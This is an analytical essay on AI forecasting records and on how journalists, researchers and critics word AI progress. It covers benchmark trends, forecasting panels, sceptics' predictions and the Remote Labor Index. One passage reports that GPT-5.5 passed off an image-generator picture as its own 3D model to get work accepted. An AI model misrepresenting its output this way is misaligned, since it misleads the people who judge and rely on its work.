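But the same tests don't support the idea that progress had stalled. GPT-5's time horizon on METR's original tasks was 26 times as long as GPT-4's. That is 4.7 doublings in 29 months, or about one every six months, slightly faster than the trend of one every seven months that METR had published in March. GPT-5 seemed a small step mainly because OpenAI had released several models better than GPT-4 in between, including o3 only four months earlier. Those models had already delivered most of the leap that people expected from the new version number.

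In December 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published "The great AI hype correction of 2025", which advised readers to reset their expectations because language models were not the whole of AI, companies were finding the technology hard to put to use, and the investment might be a bubble. This was sensible business advice, but the mood that autumn was a misleading guide to what the models would soon be able to do. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had a time horizon of about five hours. According to Todd, the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026.

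The correction was therefore justified as a response to Altman's promises, but anyone who took it as a verdict on the technology was mistaken. A product can disappoint buyers while the trend it belongs to continues, especially when its maker has told them to expect something much better.

### How the forecasting panels did

Company leaders have products to sell, so one might prefer forecasts from people who are rewarded for being right. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, tried to collect such forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of them on AI. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams, where each side tried to persuade the other. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive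 written reasons. For questions that would take decades to settle, they also rewarded people for correctly predicting the other participants' answers.

The tournament is best known for its long-range forecasts. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Participants also forecast nearer events, including when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that this would happen by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached that standard by solving five of the six problems.

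The institute's own 2025 review found the same error on three other AI tests, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation for the one event given a 2.3 percent chance.

| Test | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
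| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each figure is the probability the group gave to progress as fast as what occurred. If the four questions were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of being surprised on all of them. The real chance was much higher, because all four depended on how fast language models improved. The forecasters in effect made one large mistake about that speed, which affected all four forecasts. The institute was grading an event it had organised, but the result is more believable because it was embarrassing for the superforecasters the institute works with.

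The review found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk, so the superforecasters' short-term errors don't show that they also underestimated the risk of extinction. Someone who was wrong about the Olympiad is somewhat less credible on how fast AI improves, but the probability of extinction also depends on whether people can control the systems, which a mathematics contest doesn't test.

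The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is designed to catch such errors sooner. Over three years, it regularly surveys more than 300 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents give a median and a range for each quantity and explain their reasoning. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the results show who changes their mind and how quickly.

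Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and his scorecard uses the panel's questions. LiveCodeBench Pro, in the table, is a set of difficult programming-contest problems.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
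| Time horizon at 80 percent success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The errors on the two benchmarks were huge, while those on revenue and use were moderate. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue from the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too optimistic. His time horizon forecast of six hours was closer than most and seemed on track in October.

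Respondents to one survey, which Epoch AI reviewed, did much better on FrontierMath. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7. They were also nearly right on a test of AI research skills, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of computer-security problems. Epoch AI called them fairly close on OSWorld, where models operate a desktop computer. They had forecast 60 percent, and the best score later rose from 66.3 to 72.6. Some of the forecasts were therefore accurate, and the ones that missed were too low.

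Todd gives two reasons for his own errors, and both probably apply to others. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misjudged how scores rise. When a capability grows steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, so a person who sees only a two-point gain and expects another two will forecast too low.

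The best score on FrontierMath was 2 percent in late 2024 and 40.7 percent about a year later. If it had kept gaining the same number of percentage points a month, it would have reached about 70 percent by September 2026. Projecting the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, makes more sense because a score can't exceed 100 percent. The odds rose about 34-fold in that first year, and another nine months at the same rate would give a score of about 91 percent, close to the actual 94.

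That success is partly luck. Just after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best reported score was already 24 percent. Starting from there, the same calculation gives only 55 percent for September 2026. The starting point helped as well as the scale, and a forecaster in 2025 couldn't have known which starting point to use.

Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. He wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". These forecasts were right, even though the people who made them badly underestimated the models. A reader in 2026 therefore can't infer from a calm economy that the technology is weak.

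### Zitron's predictions

Ed Zitron is probably the most widely quoted of the people who say AI is a bubble with little value in it. He runs a public-relations firm, a popular podcast and a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers, according to a *Wired* profile quoted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). Like company leaders, he has a financial interest in his argument. *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) opens with an advertisement for his $70-a-year premium newsletter.

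In 2026, the programmer and essayist Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's record in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu excluded predictions that ChatGPT seemed to have misread, that nothing could refute, or that were bound to come true. Luu's verdict on the rest was that Zitron had been "wrong on roughly everything".

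These are some of the claims Luu examined:

- In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, and the other two also grew by double digits in both years.
- He said a price as high as $10 billion was not plausible for Cursor, the company behind a popular AI code editor. It sold in 2026 for $60 billion.
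- He wrote that Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the chief executive should lose his job over it. Gemini reached 750 million.
- He expected the AI bubble to burst no later than the second quarter of 2026. It didn't.

Zitron also underclaimed AI progress that had already happened. In December 2024 he wrote that generative AI's products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year before. Publicly available results show that the best FrontierMath score rose from 24 percent or less to over 40 percent between those dates.

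Zitron was sometimes careless with numbers too. He calculated Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $3.6 billion and thought this suggested something improper. The journalist Timothy B. Lee examined his spreadsheet and found that it left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two autumn months as one. With those errors fixed, the company's figures made sense.

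Luu doesn't work for an AI company, holds only index funds and some small investments in startups, and has also criticised optimists, concluding in an earlier review that famous futurists were mostly wrong. But Luu's contempt for Zitron is plain throughout the post, and one person judged all the predictions. Luu admits that the post almost certainly contains errors, has already corrected one about which OpenAI model a prediction referred to, and says that several people should rate the predictions independently. It was also a little unfortunate that an OpenAI product chose the predictions, since Zitron is a fierce critic of OpenAI, though nothing suggests that this changed the result.

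One of Luu's exclusions removed a supposed failure from Zitron's record. A Reddit user had claimed that Zitron predicted OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had actually said that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu didn't count this as a success either, because a company that is losing money must do one or the other.

Some of Zitron's arguments are still open. Tsai quotes a reader who thinks he is right that OpenAI and Anthropic will struggle to earn enough to pay for their commitments, that managers push AI on staff without understanding it, and that unneeded data centres could cause a financial crisis. Economists with much better records than his share the worry about data centres. A crash would vindicate those arguments, but not his claims about the models.

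Heer (2026) reports in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* that when *Vanity Fair* asked Zitron about his failed predictions, he said he had learned a lot since 2024. By then he was making fewer predictions with dates. Luu found almost none after November 2025 that anyone could yet check.

### Marcus's record

Gary Marcus is a more serious critic, and his record is mixed. In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", a March 2022 essay in the magazine *Nautilus*, he argued that neural networks were unreliable whenever mistakes mattered, that making them bigger would not fix this, and that AI needed to combine them with symbolic methods, meaning programs that follow explicit rules. Marcus had founded companies on related ideas, so he too had an interest in the answer.

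The title was wrong if it meant that deep learning would stop improving, since ChatGPT came out eight months later. Marcus has said that he meant a wall on particular problems, such as reliability and truthfulness, and the essay does concentrate on those. It gave no date or measure, so supporters can still cite chatbot mistakes as evidence for it, while opponents cite benchmark results against it. Both sides can also cite the formal proofs of 2026, because language models found them and the symbolic checker Lean confirmed them, as Marcus might have hoped.

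His dated predictions are more useful. On Christmas Day 2022, before GPT-4's release, he predicted that it would still make things up, reason unreliably about the physical world and mathematics, and fall short of general intelligence. He was right on all three. In March 2024 he predicted that by the end of the year there would be seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, a price war, no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no solution to models inventing facts. That was an excellent forecast, and most company leaders would have done worse. For 2025 he predicted that companies would promote AI agents endlessly but that the agents would be unreliable outside narrow uses, which was true for most of the year.

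His financial forecasts were poor. In August 2024, as share prices fell sharply, he wrote that the AI bubble would probably collapse within days or weeks. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion. He also dismissed Eric Schmidt's correct forecast about open mathematical problems as fantasy.

Marcus tends to be right that a specific flaw will survive the next model, but wrong that it will stop the technology from doing something important. For example, GPT-4 did make things up, but hundreds of millions of people still used it.

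To his credit, Marcus has put money on his views. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a prize-worthy book, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who can't program, and turning written mathematical proofs into formal ones. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000. On money alone, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if he is more than 91 percent sure of winning (20 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.91). Because the bet has judged tasks, a deadline and stakes on both sides, we will learn more from its result than from another essay arguing that AI has hit a wall.

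### Why the scores are hard to compare

The result of these comparisons depends heavily on whose predictions are included. Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic would look worse if he gave more weight to Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human the following year, or within two years. Counting Schmidt, who formerly ran Google, among the leaders would make the finding look better. The Reddit list of Zitron's failures had the same weakness. The panels avoid this problem by fixing their questions in advance.

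Safe predictions can also hide bad ones. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the difference between each prediction's stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not) and averages the results. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose a pundit makes ten bold predictions at 99 percent and all of them fail. The pundit's score is 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. If the pundit adds 90 predictions at 99.9 percent that were bound to come true, such as that a loss-making company will either raise money or close, the score improves to about 0.10. That is much better than 0.25, even though the pundit was wrong on every prediction that people cared about.

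"PhD-level expert" and "hitting a wall" have no agreed test, so the speaker can always claim success. Zitron told *Vanity Fair* that language models are "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry" without "all of the insane financialization". The industry already takes in more than three times that, but he can still claim to be right by attributing the difference to financialization.

Self-grading makes this worse. Ray Kurzweil's admirers often cite his claim that 86 percent of his predictions came true, but Luu graded the same predictions and got 7 percent. Luu may have been too strict, but disagreement over a few borderline cases can't explain a gap of 79 points. Most of the grades in these records come from someone with an interest in the result. Todd graded himself, Amodei declared his own forecast true, and the institute graded its own tournament. The Olympiad result, the FrontierMath scores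 and the sale price of Cursor are better evidence, because the forecasters had no part in deciding them.

Benchmark scores also rise faster than usefulness. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year. Only 28 percent noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI. In the same period, LiveCodeBench Pro scores far exceeded every group's average forecast.

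The drop is hard to interpret. Models didn't become less capable, and METR's randomised trial showed that developers are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. They may have stopped comparing their work with how it was before AI, or the first survey may have caught them at their most enthusiastic. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output, so some of the time saved may have become work for someone else. To predict both the benchmark scores and the survey answers correctly, a forecaster would have needed two different models, one of what AI can do in a test and one of what happens when workplaces adopt it.

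## How newspapers, researchers and critics word fast progress

Most people learn about AI from news stories, and critics often accuse the press of spreading hype. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) tested this accusation in *Disappointment or hype?* and found that coverage in three leading American newspapers was mostly cautious.

The researchers collected 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022 that had AI as a main subject and mentioned it in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, such as whether an article focused on benefits or costs and whom it quoted. The students also looked for "hype rhetoric" (extremely positive or grandiose expectations) and "disappointment rhetoric" (statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises). When they coded the same articles, their results agreed closely.

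Most of the 208 articles contained neither kind of rhetoric, and disappointment was more common than hype. Grandiose statements usually took up a sentence or two and came from people developing the product under discussion. Nine articles in ten were mainly about the present, and only five mentioned a fear of massive job losses.

| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly costs | Mainly benefits | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
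| *Washington Post* | 48 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| *New York Times* | 60 | 43% | 38% | 18% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 27% | 58% | 15% |
| All three | 208 | 37% | 46% | 17% |

Whether an article emphasised benefits depended more on whom it quoted than on which newspaper published it. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product, 71 percent emphasised benefits, compared with 12 percent of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Some of this gap probably comes from the subject, since reporters call the maker about a product launch but someone else about a scandal. Still, readers can learn a good deal about how far to trust an upbeat story by checking whom it quotes.

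The study ends five months before ChatGPT came out, so it can't settle complaints about the press today. Coverage had also dipped at the time, after a peak in 2019 and before a surge in 2023. Bareis read *New York Times* articles from the two years after the study ends and found them far more dramatic.

Vicsek and colleagues measured the articles' tone but did not check their accuracy. Some of the articles described AI as advancing in small, subtle steps, and some welcomed slow progress because it protected jobs. Cautious coverage can also understate progress, and readers who believed these articles would have been badly prepared for the following year.

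Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025) conclude in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, drawing on several other studies, that journalists do sustain hype. One study found that Chinese coverage of ChatGPT was often sensational and relied on technology companies and their executives. Another found that leading newspapers in the United States, Brazil and the Netherlands did not fundamentally question the assumption that AI will change society. It is fair to call sensational coverage hype, but the assumption that AI will change society would be hype only if it lacked support, and it has plenty. The two groups of researchers therefore disagree partly because they count different things as hype.

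### Words with two meanings

Even a reporter who does not want to exaggerate has to choose verbs, and most words have several related meanings. This is usually harmless. LaCroix and colleagues, who coined "glosslighting" for the use of technical terms that bring to mind a human ability, distinguish this ordinary ambiguity from strategic ambiguity, in which a speaker benefits from having two meanings available at once.

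"Reasoning" is one of their examples. In a 2022 paper, researchers got language models to write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, and called the steps a "chain of thought". They put "reasoning" in quotation marks in the text and left open whether the network was really doing it. But the title states that the method "elicits reasoning", with no quotation marks around the word. Technical reports on later models credited chain of thought with improving the models' reasoning. The meaning of "understand" can shift in the same way. An engineer may mean only that a program scores well on questions about a text, while a reader pictures someone grasping what the text is about.

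LaCroix and colleagues argue that researchers are responsible for misunderstandings they could easily have foreseen, and that a footnote disclaiming the everyday meaning doesn't excuse them, though they don't accuse anyone of lying. They also show that researchers chose their words. In 1982, researchers working on text used "hallucination" for a complete misreading that a program gave with no sign of error, and thought that giving no answer would be better. Researchers working on images later used the word for invented detail that could be useful.

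They accept that metaphors can help, as when computer scientists borrowed "reward" from psychology and their algorithms later helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine neurons do. But they think such words cause trouble when people use them outside a small community that knows their limits.

The paper is right about the ambiguity, but it has no experiment on what readers take from these words. Its remedy, using only literal descriptions of the mechanism, can mislead people just as badly. A language model does produce text by predicting fragments one after another, but someone who hears only that will probably think of the word suggestions on a phone, and would never guess that such a system could find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A critic challenged on this can reply that "prediction" was meant in the technical sense. LaCroix and colleagues complain of the same retreat, but here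 it defends a description that understates the system. Williams lists "fancy auto-complete" among the descriptions that a responsible sceptic should avoid.

Literal descriptions can also hide dangers. LaCroix and colleagues explain that an "agent" is simply a loop in which a program generates text, uses tools and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. This description is accurate, and it is a good answer to a company that blames its agent for a mistake. But a manager deciding whether to connect the loop to the office email also needs to know that it can send messages nobody has approved.

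Writers usually do better to report what the system did and under what conditions. Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 questions about contracts correctly when it writes out its steps and 61 when it doesn't. If readers have those figures, using or avoiding the word "reasoning" will make little difference to their understanding. "The chatbot cited a court case that does not exist" is also clearer than "the chatbot hallucinated" and much clearer than "the model produced a statistically likely sequence".

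### Advice to journalists, and a chief executive's advice to himself

In September 2022 two computer scientists at Princeton, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, published "Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism". They had analysed more than 50 articles from major publications and found the same faults again and again. The faults fall into four groups:

- bad comparisons between AI and people, including pictures of humanoid robots beside stories about ordinary software;
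- hyperbole and claims that nobody could refute, including uncritical comparisons with electricity or the Industrial Revolution;
- reliance on people with an interest in the product, whose publicity phrases the reporter repeats;
- missing limitations, including performance figures with no indication of how uncertain they are.

An easily overlooked pitfall in the last group is when a reporter attributes a limitation to "skeptics", which makes a documented fact sound like the opinion of a few disgruntled people.

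Vicsek and colleagues' figures on sources support the advice about interested parties. The list is less helpful for avoiding the opposite error, understating progress. It came out two months before ChatGPT and has no entry for citing an old model's failure as if it described current ones. It also warns about comparisons with human skill, which do mislead when the writer leaves out the conditions, but most readers can't tell whether a score is good without some comparison to people.

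"Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes the good that AI could do. Amodei explained that he had said little on the subject before because a company that talks about the benefits of its own technology can sound like a propagandist. He was put off by people who describe the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and thought it dangerous to treat practical goals in religious terms. He also thought that a science-fiction tone makes people take claims less seriously and brings in assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. He wrote "powerful AI" instead of "artificial general intelligence", which he considered imprecise and loaded with hype.

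His claims were still bold. He suggested that powerful AI, which he thought could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. His restraint was in the wording, and he was right that readers can examine a number of years more easily than a promise of salvation. But a calm tone can make a speculative claim sound better supported than it is. He also used less restrained language, including the phrase that people remember from the essay, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

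### Sceptics who accept the progress

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their own view of AI in the April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and whose effects depend on slow changes in organisations and laws. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they are not predicting that AI will be unimportant.

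Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish better AI methods from the products that companies build with them, the adoption of those products, and the reorganisation of work that makes them productive. The later steps take time even when the first is fast. Factories got little extra productivity from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In their own list of pitfalls, they warn against uncritical comparisons between AI and electricity, but here they use the comparison to make a specific point about delay.

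They also made two testable predictions: AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

In September 2025 they clarified that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. That November they published an essay with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others from the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, and that models would probably soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. They also agreed that a strong form of artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. The thesis therefore depends partly on when such a system arrives, and much of the remaining dispute is about how likely an early arrival is.

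The evidence so far is mixed. Models improved enormously between 2024 and 2026 without a large effect on GDP or employment, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. That is harder to reconcile with the view that AI is a slow technology, though it concerns only the first step, improving the models.

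The title causes the same kind of trouble as *AI 2027*. Most people will take "normal" to mean ordinary and will not guess that the word covers electricity. The essay explains its special meaning, but the researchers who put "reasoning" in quotation marks also explained theirs.

Williams counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, and broadly includes himself. He describes their opponents as holding three beliefs: within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI; this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at almost every mental task; and those systems will transform the world very soon after. Each belief predicts the direction, speed and scale of a change, and responsible sceptics dispute the speed and scale. They do not deny abilities that AI has shown or is clearly about to gain, nor do they predict that deep learning will soon stop improving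 or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy.

He is doubtful partly because changes this large and fast almost never happen, so anyone who predicts one needs very good evidence. But he thinks none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, so sceptics must allow that they may be wrong. He wants that possibility to weigh heavily in collective decisions. An unlikely outcome can still be worth preparing for, as with the dam.

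Separating direction from speed helps writers, because evidence often supports a claim about one and not the other. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can contribute to mathematics at the highest level, but it is very weak evidence about when hospitals will work differently. Williams makes rather too much of the agreement about direction, though. Simon and Newell correctly predicted that a computer would become chess champion, but it happened thirty years later than they expected. A minister planning schools or pensions mostly needs to know whether change will take five years or fifty.

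### One score in three sentences

The results of *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) look tiny or huge depending on how one words them. The index contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay or offered as samples of their work, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. A typical project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three people then compare the result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

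In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the projects, or 2.5 percent. Those six were cheap, worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, so Manus scored only 1.2 percent by value. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic announced a model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that scored 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects, according to the table on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

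Here is an inflated sentence about this result:

> AI can now do 41 percent of remote jobs, up from almost none a year ago.

A deflated one:

> Despite all the hype, even the best AI still botches most freelance work.

And an accurate one:

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had matched or beaten a paid professional's work on 41.3 percent of the 240 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In October 2025, the best AI agent did so on 2.5 percent.

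| | Inflated | Deflated | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | "remote jobs" | "freelance work" | 240 freelance projects in a named test |
| Standard | None; "can do" | None; "botches" | At least as good as a paid professional's work |
| Comparison | "almost none" | None | 2.5 percent, by the best agent |
| Date | "now" | "still" | October 2025 and November 2026 |

The worst fault in the inflated sentence is the word "jobs". A job involves many projects, as well as finding out what the client wants and dealing with colleagues. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to clients or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. In Epoch AI's test on its own work, Hong found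 that this same model did not meet the employee standard on any task. "Can do" also suggests reliability, but an employer can't tell in advance which 41 percent will turn out well, so someone has to check everything.

The deflated sentence is harder to fault, because most of the projects did fail. But it omits the actual news, the rise from 2.5 percent, and "still" implies that nothing has changed. "Botches" suggests gross incompetence, but an agent can fail just by producing work noticeably worse than a professional's. If the writer had followed Bowman's rule of thumb for reporting failures, the sentence would at least have named the model.

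Coverage has varied in whether it emphasizes the projects AI can complete or the ones it can't. In July 2026 an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, scored about 16 percent, and a headline read *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026), in *AI打工大排行*, stressed that more than four-fifths of the projects were still beyond AI. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the name of the index, both scores and both dates in one sentence, so an accurate description can be short. A headline writer could have written "AI matches professionals on 41% of freelance test projects, up from 2.5%".

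A careful writer with more space would add how the testers ran the agents. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the index's set-up changed between 2025 and July 2026. The new set-up gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was usually $50 per project, but $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Some of the rise since 2025 therefore comes from better tools and more spending.

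Anthropic's table doesn't give the budget or tools behind the 41.3 percent, and Anthropic describes the method in a separate document. The table also lists scores of 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1, 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. If Anthropic used the same set-up for all the models, most of the latest jump is due to the model.

The pass rate also depends on who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older AI models. The automated judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 percent of the projects, while human judges had passed it on 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and supplied an attractive picture from an image generator as if it showed the model, a mismatch that a judge can notice only by opening the 3D file.

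If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the score's 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 35 to 47 percent. They aren't quite a random sample, because the makers removed kinds of work they couldn't easily test. Fable 5's score changed slightly because US export controls interrupted its testing. It was 16.1 percent after 218 projects, and the figure for July is now 15.8 percent.

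A writer can express the same change in different ways. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold, and the failure rate fell by two-fifths, from 97.5 to 58.7 percent. Both statements are correct, but each gives a very different impression on its own. Printing the earlier and later scores lets readers work out either. A writer shouldn't convert the score into hours of work, as one can with METR's tasks, because on this index the agents do no worse on projects that took people longer. They can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music that a professional writes down quickly.

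These sentences need a date because they become outdated. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that AI systems were "far from capable" of handling the diverse demands of remote work on their own, and that agents performed "near the floor". Both descriptions were fair in October 2025, but the second is wrong if repeated today without the date.

### When "unprecedented" is a claim one can check

Many editors would cut the word "unprecedented" on sight, and *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and colleagues, 2026) gives them some support. It sets out rules for spotting promotional adjectives and applies them to 1,270 sentences from American grant applications in biomedicine. Four annotators often disagreed at first but agreed almost completely after discussing the rules. They labelled 917 of the sentences as hype.

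Under these rules, "unprecedented", "unparalleled", "revolutionary" and "groundbreaking" nearly always count as hype, because applicants nearly always use them to promote their work. "Unparalleled results" counts even if the results have no parallel. Batalo and colleagues say that they are detecting a style of language, not checking facts.

That rule makes sense for grant applications, where every applicant claims to be exceptional. It works poorly for AI in 2026, because some things have happened for the first time, and a writer who isn't allowed to say so will understate them. If hype means going beyond the evidence, a true superlative with good evidence isn't hype.

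"Unprecedented" is a strong claim because a single earlier case refutes it. Kevin Weil made a similar claim when he called ten Erdős problems "previously unsolved", and it was refuted when the solutions turned out to be in existing papers. A writer can make the claim checkable by stating what quantity is at its highest, among which cases and over what period, but only if someone has kept records of the earlier cases.

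"Fable 5.2's score is the highest in Anthropic's table" includes the measure and the comparison group, which "AI is making unprecedented progress" leaves out, and anyone can confirm it in a few seconds. But it is a small claim, because the Remote Labor Index was only a year old and almost any large rise on it would have been a record. A superlative means more when the records go back a long way and many people have tried to beat them.

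Williams writes in his essay that AI companies have built "perhaps the fastest-growing industry in human history". One could check this by comparing how many years each industry took to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in inflation-adjusted annual revenue. Percentage growth alone would be a bad measure, because a tiny industry can grow a hundredfold and still be tiny. Counting profits or customers instead of revenue could also change the answer.

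He also writes that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century". This is a judgement, and he presents it as one by writing "might". No measurement could settle it, because mathematicians have no agreed scale of importance. A reporter who wants to use it should say whose judgement it is, or ask several mathematicians who had no part in the work.

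Often the comparison is more impressive than the adjective. For 167 years nobody could prove the Riemann hypothesis.
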